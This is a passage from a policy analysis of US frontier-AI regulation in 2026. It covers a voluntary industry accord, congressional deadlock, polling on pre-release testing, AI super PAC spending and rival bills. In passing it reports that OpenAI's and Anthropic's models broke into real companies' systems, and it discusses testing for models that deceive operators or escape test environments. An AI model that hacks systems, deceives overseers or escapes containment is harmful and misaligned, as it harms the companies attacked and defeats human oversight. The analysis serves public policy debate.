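| Internal audits | Other staff of the same company |
| External audits | Outside auditors or evaluators |
| Board oversight | The company's directors |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. None of the four layers gives government testers a right to see a model before release, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

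The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in one respect, its scope. Those pledges covered testing before release, while controls, audits and board oversight can cover a company's whole operation. That includes work on models it never sells, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. An outside auditor might have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its riskiest tests. But the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with evaluators that autumn left the companies considerable control over what outsiders could see and publish.

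### Why Congress did not act

Trump's opposition was probably the largest obstacle. Republicans controlled both chambers, and few of them had reason to defy the President over a complicated bill weeks before an election. Trump could also have vetoed any bill that passed. But his posts of 14 September do not fully explain the failure, because Cantwell had objected five days earlier, and Thune and Cruz kept negotiating afterwards. The posts did more to discourage other Republicans from joining the talks than to end them directly.

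The congressional calendar helps explain why the talks stalled when they did, but it is a weaker explanation for the failure to legislate. Coxon resigned shortly before the House left for a six-week recess, until after Election Day. Barrasso cited the lack of time, and even an agreed Senate bill could not have become law while the House was away. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, 70 days before the talks stalled. In 1962 Congress took only about three months to go from the first front-page story on thalidomide to a signed drug law, because senators had already spent years on the bill. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had still not published their bill in September 2026.

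The dispute over state law did more lasting damage. Republicans and industry were drawn to a federal bill partly because it would override state rules, but this alienated Democrats who otherwise wanted strong regulation. The coalition letter made the same demand from outside Congress. A stronger testing requirement might have persuaded Cantwell to accept some preemption, but it would also have made the bill harder for Johnson and Trump to support, and extra time alone would not have solved that problem.

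Distrust of federal power took several forms. Kennedy wanted companies to control the shutdown switch, while Trahan did not want security agencies to run the oversight. After the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, some Democrats may also have hesitated to give it authority over which models Americans could use. Legal limits on the power to block models could have addressed part of this concern, so distrust better explains why the details were difficult than why Congress had no bill at all.

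The incidents put less pressure on Congress than past disasters had. Nobody died, the victims were mostly technology companies, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. Solender notes that crises still produce bipartisan laws, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The first two mainly authorized spending, which is easier to agree on than new duties for a powerful industry. The hacks gave lawmakers a reason to act, but no bill had enough existing support for that to get it passed.

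The accord came too late to have caused the September stalemate in Congress, since Semafor reported the breakdown hours before the companies met Trump. But Johnson had announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, so Republicans had known for two weeks that an alternative to legislation might be coming. Once signed, the accord let opponents of a mandate argue that companies had already accepted outside checks. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Penalizing a company that refused an audit would probably have required Congress to pass a law.

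## 2023–2026: public opinion and what changes it

Most Americans want companies to have powerful AI models tested before release, and already did before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. The size of this majority depends heavily on which alternatives a pollster offers. Public support has not produced a law, partly because voters who want one don't know which party would pass it.

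### Support for testing

The most direct question about a testing mandate comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Support was 89 percent and opposition 12 percent, which total more than 100 because of rounding. Sixty percent of those aged 65 and over expressed strong support, compared with 45 percent of those under 30.

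Gallup asked about the same subject in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88 percent favored keeping the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans. The survey also found that 72 percent of all adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems.

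In late September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". The poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86 percent supported this and 9 percent opposed it. The question did not mention tests or release dates, but a company could hardly show that it met a safety standard without testing its models.

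Groups that campaign for AI regulation have paid for several other polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing and 12 percent wanted no testing before release, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It found that 65 percent preferred required review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred voluntary review, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority*.

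That 65 percent is a better guide to the choice before Congress than Verasight's 89 percent, because the AI Policy Institute's respondents could choose voluntary review, which the White House already offers, while Verasight's could only accept or reject a requirement. Some people who would accept a mandate evidently find the voluntary system good enough. The polls were only about a week apart, but one sampled all adults and the other likely voters.

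The AI Policy Institute wants regulation and therefore has an interest in publishing a high number, so it is reassuring that its figure was the lower one. But it also chose its wording to make the dangers vivid. In a question about government testing, it mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before asking for an opinion (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

### Slowing down

Many people want both testing and slower AI development, though the two are separate preferences. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same month, Verasight found that 63 percent wanted AI to slow down and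 5 percent wanted it to speed up.

Results varied widely in other September polls. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans said it would be good to slow development (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac offered four choices about what companies should do, and 77 percent of respondents chose one of the two cautious ones: 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

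The polls consistently show that few people want AI development to speed up. They also show that most people who want it slowed do not want it stopped, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September. Slowing AI without stopping it is closer to a testing mandate than to the pause Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

### Who should test, and who should decide

In its June survey, Verasight also found that 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". This question is easier than the one Congress faces, because respondents could assume that someone had already settled the issues lawmakers mainly disagree about: which agency should decide that a model is dangerous, what evidence it should need and how a company could appeal.

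Support was much lower when Verasight asked who should have the final say in disputes between government and AI companies in general. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent were unsure. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, but 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The question about outside review had not offered that option, so some of the 89 percent who supported review had probably never thought about the subject.

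Most Americans have little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves, and 9 percent thought they mainly wanted to protect the public.

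Distrust of the government could weaken support for a mandate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used a national survey from 2023, found that support for AI regulation was higher among people with more trust in the government and lower among those with more trust in AI companies. In 2026 Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to distrust the government's ability to regulate AI, presumably because a Republican was President. Democrats may therefore want a strong law but hesitate to let this administration enforce it. Independent testers, whom 72 percent chose in the Gallup survey, would reduce that problem but not remove it, because a public body would still have to decide which testers qualified.

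### Sampling error and wording

A poll of a random sample can differ from the whole population by chance. For a question that divides people about evenly, the usual 95 percent margin of error, in percentage points, is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) × 100**

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Weighting the answers so that the sample matches the population makes the margin larger. Based on sample size alone, AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 people would have a margin of 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. The margin on a change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points, and party subgroups have larger margins still.

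Different wording often produces much larger differences than these. The table pairs questions on the same subject.

| Subject | One way of asking | Another way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside review | 89% support it when they can only accept or reject it | 65% prefer it when voluntary review is the alternative |
| Halting development | 67% favour a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 30% choose to stop when slowing down is also an option |
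| Competition with China | 69% call staying ahead of China important | About 20% prefer rapid development to stay ahead over a careful approach |

The 67 percent comes from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. Verasight asked only about systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause. That autumn, just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, supported an immediate halt until developers could prove safety. In September 2026, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams. Quinnipiac's 30 percent suggests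 that many people in these majorities would settle for something milder if a pollster offered it. The AI Policy Institute found the same preference in June, when voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21.

The first China figure is from Quinnipiac's September poll, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The second is from a December 2025 Fox News poll that made registered voters choose between caution and speed. In that poll, 8 in 10 chose caution, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). When people can endorse both goals, they usually do, so a politician can cite real majorities both for beating China and for slowing down.

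Polls so far have found high support for regulation even when the question names a drawback, though politicians often assume that support falls once people hear the drawbacks. Gallup and Quinnipiac both mentioned slower development and still found 80 and 86 percent support, respectively. But this was a weak test, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and may see slower development as a benefit. A stricter test would name a drawback that respondents would mind, such as a year's wait for a model that helped doctors find treatments. Advertising against a mandate would presumably focus on drawbacks like that.

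### Before and after the summer incidents

OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in became public on 21 July 2026, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic followed on 8 September. The table shows the nearest available poll results before and after these events. The second and third rows each compare results for the same question from the same pollster, while the first compares similar questions from two pollsters.

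| Answer | Spring or earlier | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 63% (Pew, February) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac) |
| Would oppose a data centre in own community | 65% (Quinnipiac, March) | 72% (Quinnipiac) |

In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 19 percent thought the pace of AI was about right and 16 percent answered "not sure." In the AP-NORC poll, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, but the share worried about speed was almost identical. The incidents do not seem to have made many more people wary of AI in general, perhaps because so many already were.

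Reuters/Ipsos repeated a question at shorter intervals. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Each poll would have needed at least about 2,000 respondents to distinguish a change of that size from chance. The August poll came after the Hugging Face disclosure, so the increase is more relevant to the September warnings from AI company staff than to the July hack.

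Opposition to local data centres rose seven points, the largest change in the table. That is probably more than sampling error, but rising electricity prices explain it better than the hack of an AI company's servers. Support for testing had little room to rise, since 89 percent already supported outside review before the hack.

### Republican voters and the President

Republican voters agree with Democrats more about rules than about speed. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats said AI regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Agreement was even closer in Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026) of 3,846 people, in which 90 percent wanted some or significant government regulation of AI, with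 little difference between the parties.

Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a poll by YouGov (2026) from 29 May to 1 June, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought it was. In late September, AP-NORC put the figures at 54 and 76 percent, a gap of 22 points instead of 5. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks before the AP-NORC poll, and his supporters may have followed him. But the two pollsters used different panels and slightly different questions, so a pollster would have to repeat the YouGov question to confirm the shift.

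Trump may have moved some Republicans, but he did not win over the public. In an AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of how he was handling AI and 67 percent disapproved (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. A Republican senator who voted for testing would probably be siding with the party's voters against its President, who can do the senator more harm in a primary.

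### Why a large majority has not produced a law

Congress responds more readily to an issue when voters will reward or punish members over it, but most AI polls don't measure whether voters would do so. Fox News found that 77 percent of voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but people can call many issues urgent without voting on them. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found 81 percent support for guardrails in states with competitive Senate races. That shows what voters prefer, but not whether any of them would abandon a candidate who disagreed.

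AI also affects most people's lives less obviously than other political issues. In Verasight's June survey, 63 percent said that AI companies had made no difference to their personal finances. Only 22 percent said the same of Trump's policies, while 58 percent said those policies had made them worse off. Voters are more likely to choose a candidate because of a loss they have already felt than because of the risk of a cyberattack.

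Even people who do care about the issue have no clear way to vote on it. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same distrust of both parties in a March NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, although 57 percent of them thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits. Neither party has a lead on AI to defend or a bad reputation to repair, so neither has much reason to spend scarce time in Congress on it.

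Majority support for testing still leaves lawmakers to decide which agency should run the tests and whether federal law should override state law. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular of the policies it tested, although several bills in Congress depend on doing so. Opponents of a mandate can also point to the Fox News poll, in which 54 percent of voters wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than the 51 percent who said the same of the federal government.

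### Arguments and cues from politicians

Researchers can test whether a message changes opinions by giving it to a random half of a sample and comparing the halves. Experiments on other political issues suggest that a good argument has a real and fairly lasting effect. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none. The pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. None of the pieces concerned AI, and outside experiments people seldom read a whole argument without soon meeting a reply.

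Researchers at the University of Maryland use a method closer to a real debate, in which people judge arguments for and against a policy before deciding. When they asked about an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, 60 to 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing and 74 to 81 percent found the supporting ones convincing, so many people found both sides convincing. In the end, 74 percent favoured a treaty. One opposing argument was that restraint would give America's enemies an advantage. This is also the main objection to an AI testing mandate, so support for a mandate might survive a serious debate about China.

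People also take cues from politicians they like or dislike. In June, Verasight asked people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, telling a random half of its sample that the proposal came from Sanders and the other half that it came from an unnamed senator. Support was 64 percent with Sanders's name and 69 percent without it. With about 845 people in each group, the margin on that difference is roughly 5 points, so the name may have had no effect on overall support. Strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with the name, which is consistent with a familiar politician hardening opinion on both sides, but these differences could also be due to chance. Verasight questioned people only once, so the experiment can't show how long any effect lasted.

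Trump's influence on Republicans matters more for a testing law. Trump had endorsed both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. If that still holds, Trump's endorsement of mandatory testing would win over many Republicans who now doubt it, and his opposition could gradually reduce the Republican majorities that support it.

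### Using AI and fearing for jobs

So far, the use of AI has grown without much improvement in trust. In Gallup's June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier, but trust stayed low. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 percent in April 2025. In a separate series that began in 2023, Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. The fall was especially sharp among people under 30.

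Regular AI users are no less cautious than other people. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public expects of companies, found in August that 78 percent of people who used AI a few times a week supported a pause in development, and daily users supported it at a similar rate. Support was lower among people who used AI less often, mainly because more of them were unsure. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, also found a link between experience with a system such as ChatGPT and levels of concern about AI. Neither survey assigned anyone to use AI, so they can't show that using it changes opinions. People who try new technology may be more likely to have opinions about it.

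More people fear unemployment than have experienced it. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 79 percent worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI. The firm noted that voters did not see job losses as an immediate threat. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate "24/7" and taking his job.

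Fear of job losses could bring more people into a coalition for AI regulation, but it might not help a testing mandate in particular, because testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack doesn't protect anyone's job. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A politician could satisfy many of them with retraining money or limits on automation without addressing testing, which opponents of a mandate might prefer.

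### Officials and experts

Researchers know much less about officials' opinions than about the public's. One of the few studies, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats' support was stronger and more consistent, but Republicans moved from minority to majority support between the two surveys. Many officials of both parties felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which would make them more dependent on advice from companies and campaigners. Local officials do not vote on federal bills, and they answered before Trump made opposition to AI regulation part of his platform, so the results are weak evidence about Republicans in Congress now.

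National security officials would have a large role under several of the proposed laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers how they weighed risks such as losing control of AI against the military need to use it (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so only large majorities in such a survey would mean much.

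Experts and the public differ widely over what AI will do to employment, the economy and healthcare, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They disagree less about regulation. The study of local officials cites research in which both American voters and AI experts favoured regulating AI, although voters considered society-wide dangers more likely and more severe than experts did. Because people who build and study AI also tend to support regulation, companies cannot easily dismiss public support for testing as ignorance.

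## November–December 2026: campaign money, the midterm elections and plans for the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The result puts Maria Cantwell, who wants compulsory testing of frontier models, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, but Democrats still lack the votes to end a Senate debate or override a veto. Rival groups of AI donors spent about $79 million on the elections and gained little. Since October, members of Congress have published several plans for frontier AI, none of which clearly requires a government test before release.

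### Who paid, and what they wanted

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent in 68 House and Senate races. The two main networks have opposite aims.

The political group Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings, shows that the group's committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Those gifts make up about 93 percent of the money raised. NOTUS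 reported a larger sum, $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but that included affiliated advocacy groups.

The filings show only part of the network's finances. One of the affiliated groups, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

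Public First wants stronger safeguards. By July its committees had spent $20.8 million, three-quarters of it supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, which identifies Anthropic as the main funder. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the committees (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a group given money for one purpose can shift its other funds to another.

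Meta spent far less on the races that outsiders have counted. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker with no named author, put spending by Meta's committees at $1.9 million by 22 June. Meta set up those committees mainly for state elections, so the figure may understate how much the company spent.

Companies report federal lobbying separately, every quarter. Those reports list what a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. An executive who lobbies only occasionally does not have to register as a lobbyist. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to President Trump just before he dropped the first draft of his testing order in May, and calls like those may have affected policy more than any campaign advertisement.

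### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, was running for the House. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First, by Stan's account, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the networks' spending on primaries.

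Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have kept a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him was not an opponent of regulation. Bores later told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. Public First had nearly twice as much money in the race as Leading the Future and still lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

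The result can't show how many votes either side's advertising moved, since the two campaigns were pushing voters in opposite directions. But the result may have changed how the industry spent its money. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

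### What wins and losses show

Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race in November. It spent about $5.2 million, including the primary, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had used the nickname "Data Center Darline". The network spent most of its other general election money on safe seats.

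Leading the Future's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows why with figures for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won 91 percent of their races, but that includes all 74 in which they were favourites. In the 18 competitive races, where money might have mattered, they won 10, or 56 percent.

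The losses are hard to interpret too. Most Republicans with support from either AI network lost close races, but so did many Republicans without it, because the Democrats' share of the national House vote rose by about nine points. The same swing makes it hard to credit Public First with its best result. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent in Colorado, and that Evans lost. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats that night, most of them presumably without Public First's help. In Alabama, the network spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through a primary, but he lost in November.

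A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who did not. Even that would miss a member of Congress who decided not to sponsor a testing bill after watching a committee spend $8 million against Bores. White thinks much of Fairshake's power depended on this sort of fear, and that its losses have weakened it. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to make a threat credible in a few primaries in 2028.

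Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to a network that opposed one of the best-known sponsors of such rules. The Brockmans gave the $25 million from their own money, not the company's, in September 2025, a year before OpenAI's request. Even so, a senator could reasonably have been unsure what OpenAI would accept.

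### Did AI matter to voters?

AI was rarely the campaign's main issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). It mattered more through data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over them helped Democrats win. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count.

Those votes are strong evidence that people do not want data centres nearby, but only weak evidence of their views on pre-release testing, because a voter worried about electricity bills may have no view on who should examine a model. Candidates could win on the issue by promising to block construction, and many who did have made no commitment on frontier safety. Investors seemed to expect tougher policy of some kind. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, although limits on data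 centres would worry shareholders at least as much as a testing law.

### The votes a mandate would need

Democrats will control both chambers for the first time since 2023 (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)). They won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still undecided on 5 December. In the Senate, their 54 members and the two independents who sit with them, Bernie Sanders and Angus King, will have a 56–44 majority over Republicans. The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat or independent defects.

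| Step | Votes needed | Democrats and allies | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly support a mandate. Josh Hawley sponsors a bill that would require testing by the Energy Department, and Jerry Moran helped write the 2024 licensing plan. Todd Young and John Kennedy have also sponsored or promoted AI bills, but Young's relies on voluntary standards and Kennedy wanted companies to control their own shutdown switches. None of the four was up for election this year, so they should all still be in the Senate in January. Getting Young and Kennedy to accept a mandate would probably mean weakening it, and supporters would then need another Republican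 for every Democrat who objected.

A veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and eleven Republican senators would have to defy him. A Senate majority could change the rules so that 51 votes were enough to end debate, but Trump could still veto the bill. A mandate therefore probably needs his signature, so supporters would have to offer him something he wants, such as limits on state AI laws, or attach the mandate to a bill he would find hard to veto.

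The new majorities will still make a difference. Mike Johnson, who thinks AI companies can regulate themselves, will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Committee chairs can summon executives, demand documents and force Republicans to vote publicly on testing. Similar hearings did much to prepare the way for the 1962 drug law.

The outgoing Congress had passed no testing law by early December. Ted Cruz had postponed any committee vote on a Senate AI bill until the last weeks of the session, and all pending bills lapse on 3 January. Government funding runs out on 11 December, so Congress has to pass at least one more spending law, and it usually passes its annual defence bill in December. Either could include an AI provision. But supporters of preemption failed to get it into the defence bill in 2025, and a testing mandate that the Senate has never debated would be harder to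 add at the last minute. Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard in the next Congress, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

### Cantwell's framework: compulsory tests, no fixed date

On 7 October, Cantwell published a six-point framework that goes much further than the bill for voluntary standards she and Young reintroduced in February. Under the framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering risks such as loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". The government and outside groups would conduct "continuous" testing of models subject to the standards, and independent auditors would check that companies complied, Roll Call reported.

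A committee aide said national security agencies could test whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether it deceives its operators or escapes. This division would partly settle the argument over whether the NSA or the Commerce Department should run the tests, since each would do the part it knows best.

Continuous testing could reach internal models and later updates, which a single check before launch would miss. But a duty to test continuously would not necessarily require a company to delay release. If a company published a model's weights on 1 March and government testers began work on 15 March, the company might have met its obligation, but the testers could no longer prevent people from using a dangerous model. The framework calls for "heightened review" of models with dangerous capabilities. This could come to include a waiting period,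 but Cantwell would need to write one into the bill.

Companies would also have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. That last condition could exclude most of the important cases. Developers already instruct their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, so a company could truthfully say that a human had asked for the work.

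Enforcement is undecided. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation, and said the framework might become more than one bill. NIST has never regulated AI companies, so Cantwell would have to give it enforcement powers or choose another agency to penalize companies that don't meet its standards.

### Two House plans on one day

On 19 November two groups of House members published competing plans. Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The July version would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce decide whether to require tests before release, and would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules on safety plans (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the Trump administration would control the appointment until January 2029.

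If the final text keeps that arrangement, Democrats who vote for it will be trusting the administration to create a mandate, even though it opposes mandates. Even a willing official could not act quickly. If the bill became law on 1 June 2027, the rules would be due on 28 November, and companies would then need time to comply. Trahan could avoid both problems by writing the duty to test into the statute and leaving only the methods to the department. According to Policy Gradients, the July bill would also require only basic competence from the auditors who check whether developers follow their own plans.

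Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act the same day. The act would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, backed by civil penalties, and would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said companies should show they had "done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

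That sounds like a requirement to produce evidence before release, and Maloy also promised "an outside set of eyes". Neither promise makes clear whether the outsiders would test the model itself or review the company's paperwork, or whether they would have to finish before launch. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text. It is too early to count the bill as a testing mandate, despite its name.

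The SAFE AI Act differs most clearly from the July FRONTIER Act on state law. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so California and New York could keep their laws and pass stricter ones. That should appeal to Democrats who opposed earlier bills because they preempted state laws. But most Republicans and technology companies wanted preemption from a federal law, and one Republican co-sponsor in the House is much weaker support than four in the Senate.

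Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and Mark Warner's are still the only ones that would clearly require a developer to give government testers a model before release.

### Which committee would write the law?

Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee, a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Different committees oversee the agencies that could run the tests. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, the Intelligence and Armed Services committees oversee the NSA, and the Energy Committee has a claim to oversee some of the national laboratories' work. A senator who chooses the testing agency therefore also largely chooses which colleagues will control the bill. A select committee could bring those colleagues together and build expertise that individual members lack.

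A select committee could also slow legislation down. Some select committees can only investigate and recommend, and if this one were limited in that way, the standing committees would have to start again with any bill it proposed. Existing chairs seldom welcome a rival, and Cantwell, who already has a framework, would have reason to prefer her own committee. A select committee would be worth some delay if it could send bills to the floor, but probably not if it only held hearings.

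Cantwell has meanwhile found at least one Republican partner on a related subject. She and Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Their letter went to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. The letter doesn't commit either senator to a mandate, but it suggests that hacking is still the easiest part of the subject for the two parties to discuss.

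### Signals from abroad and from the companies

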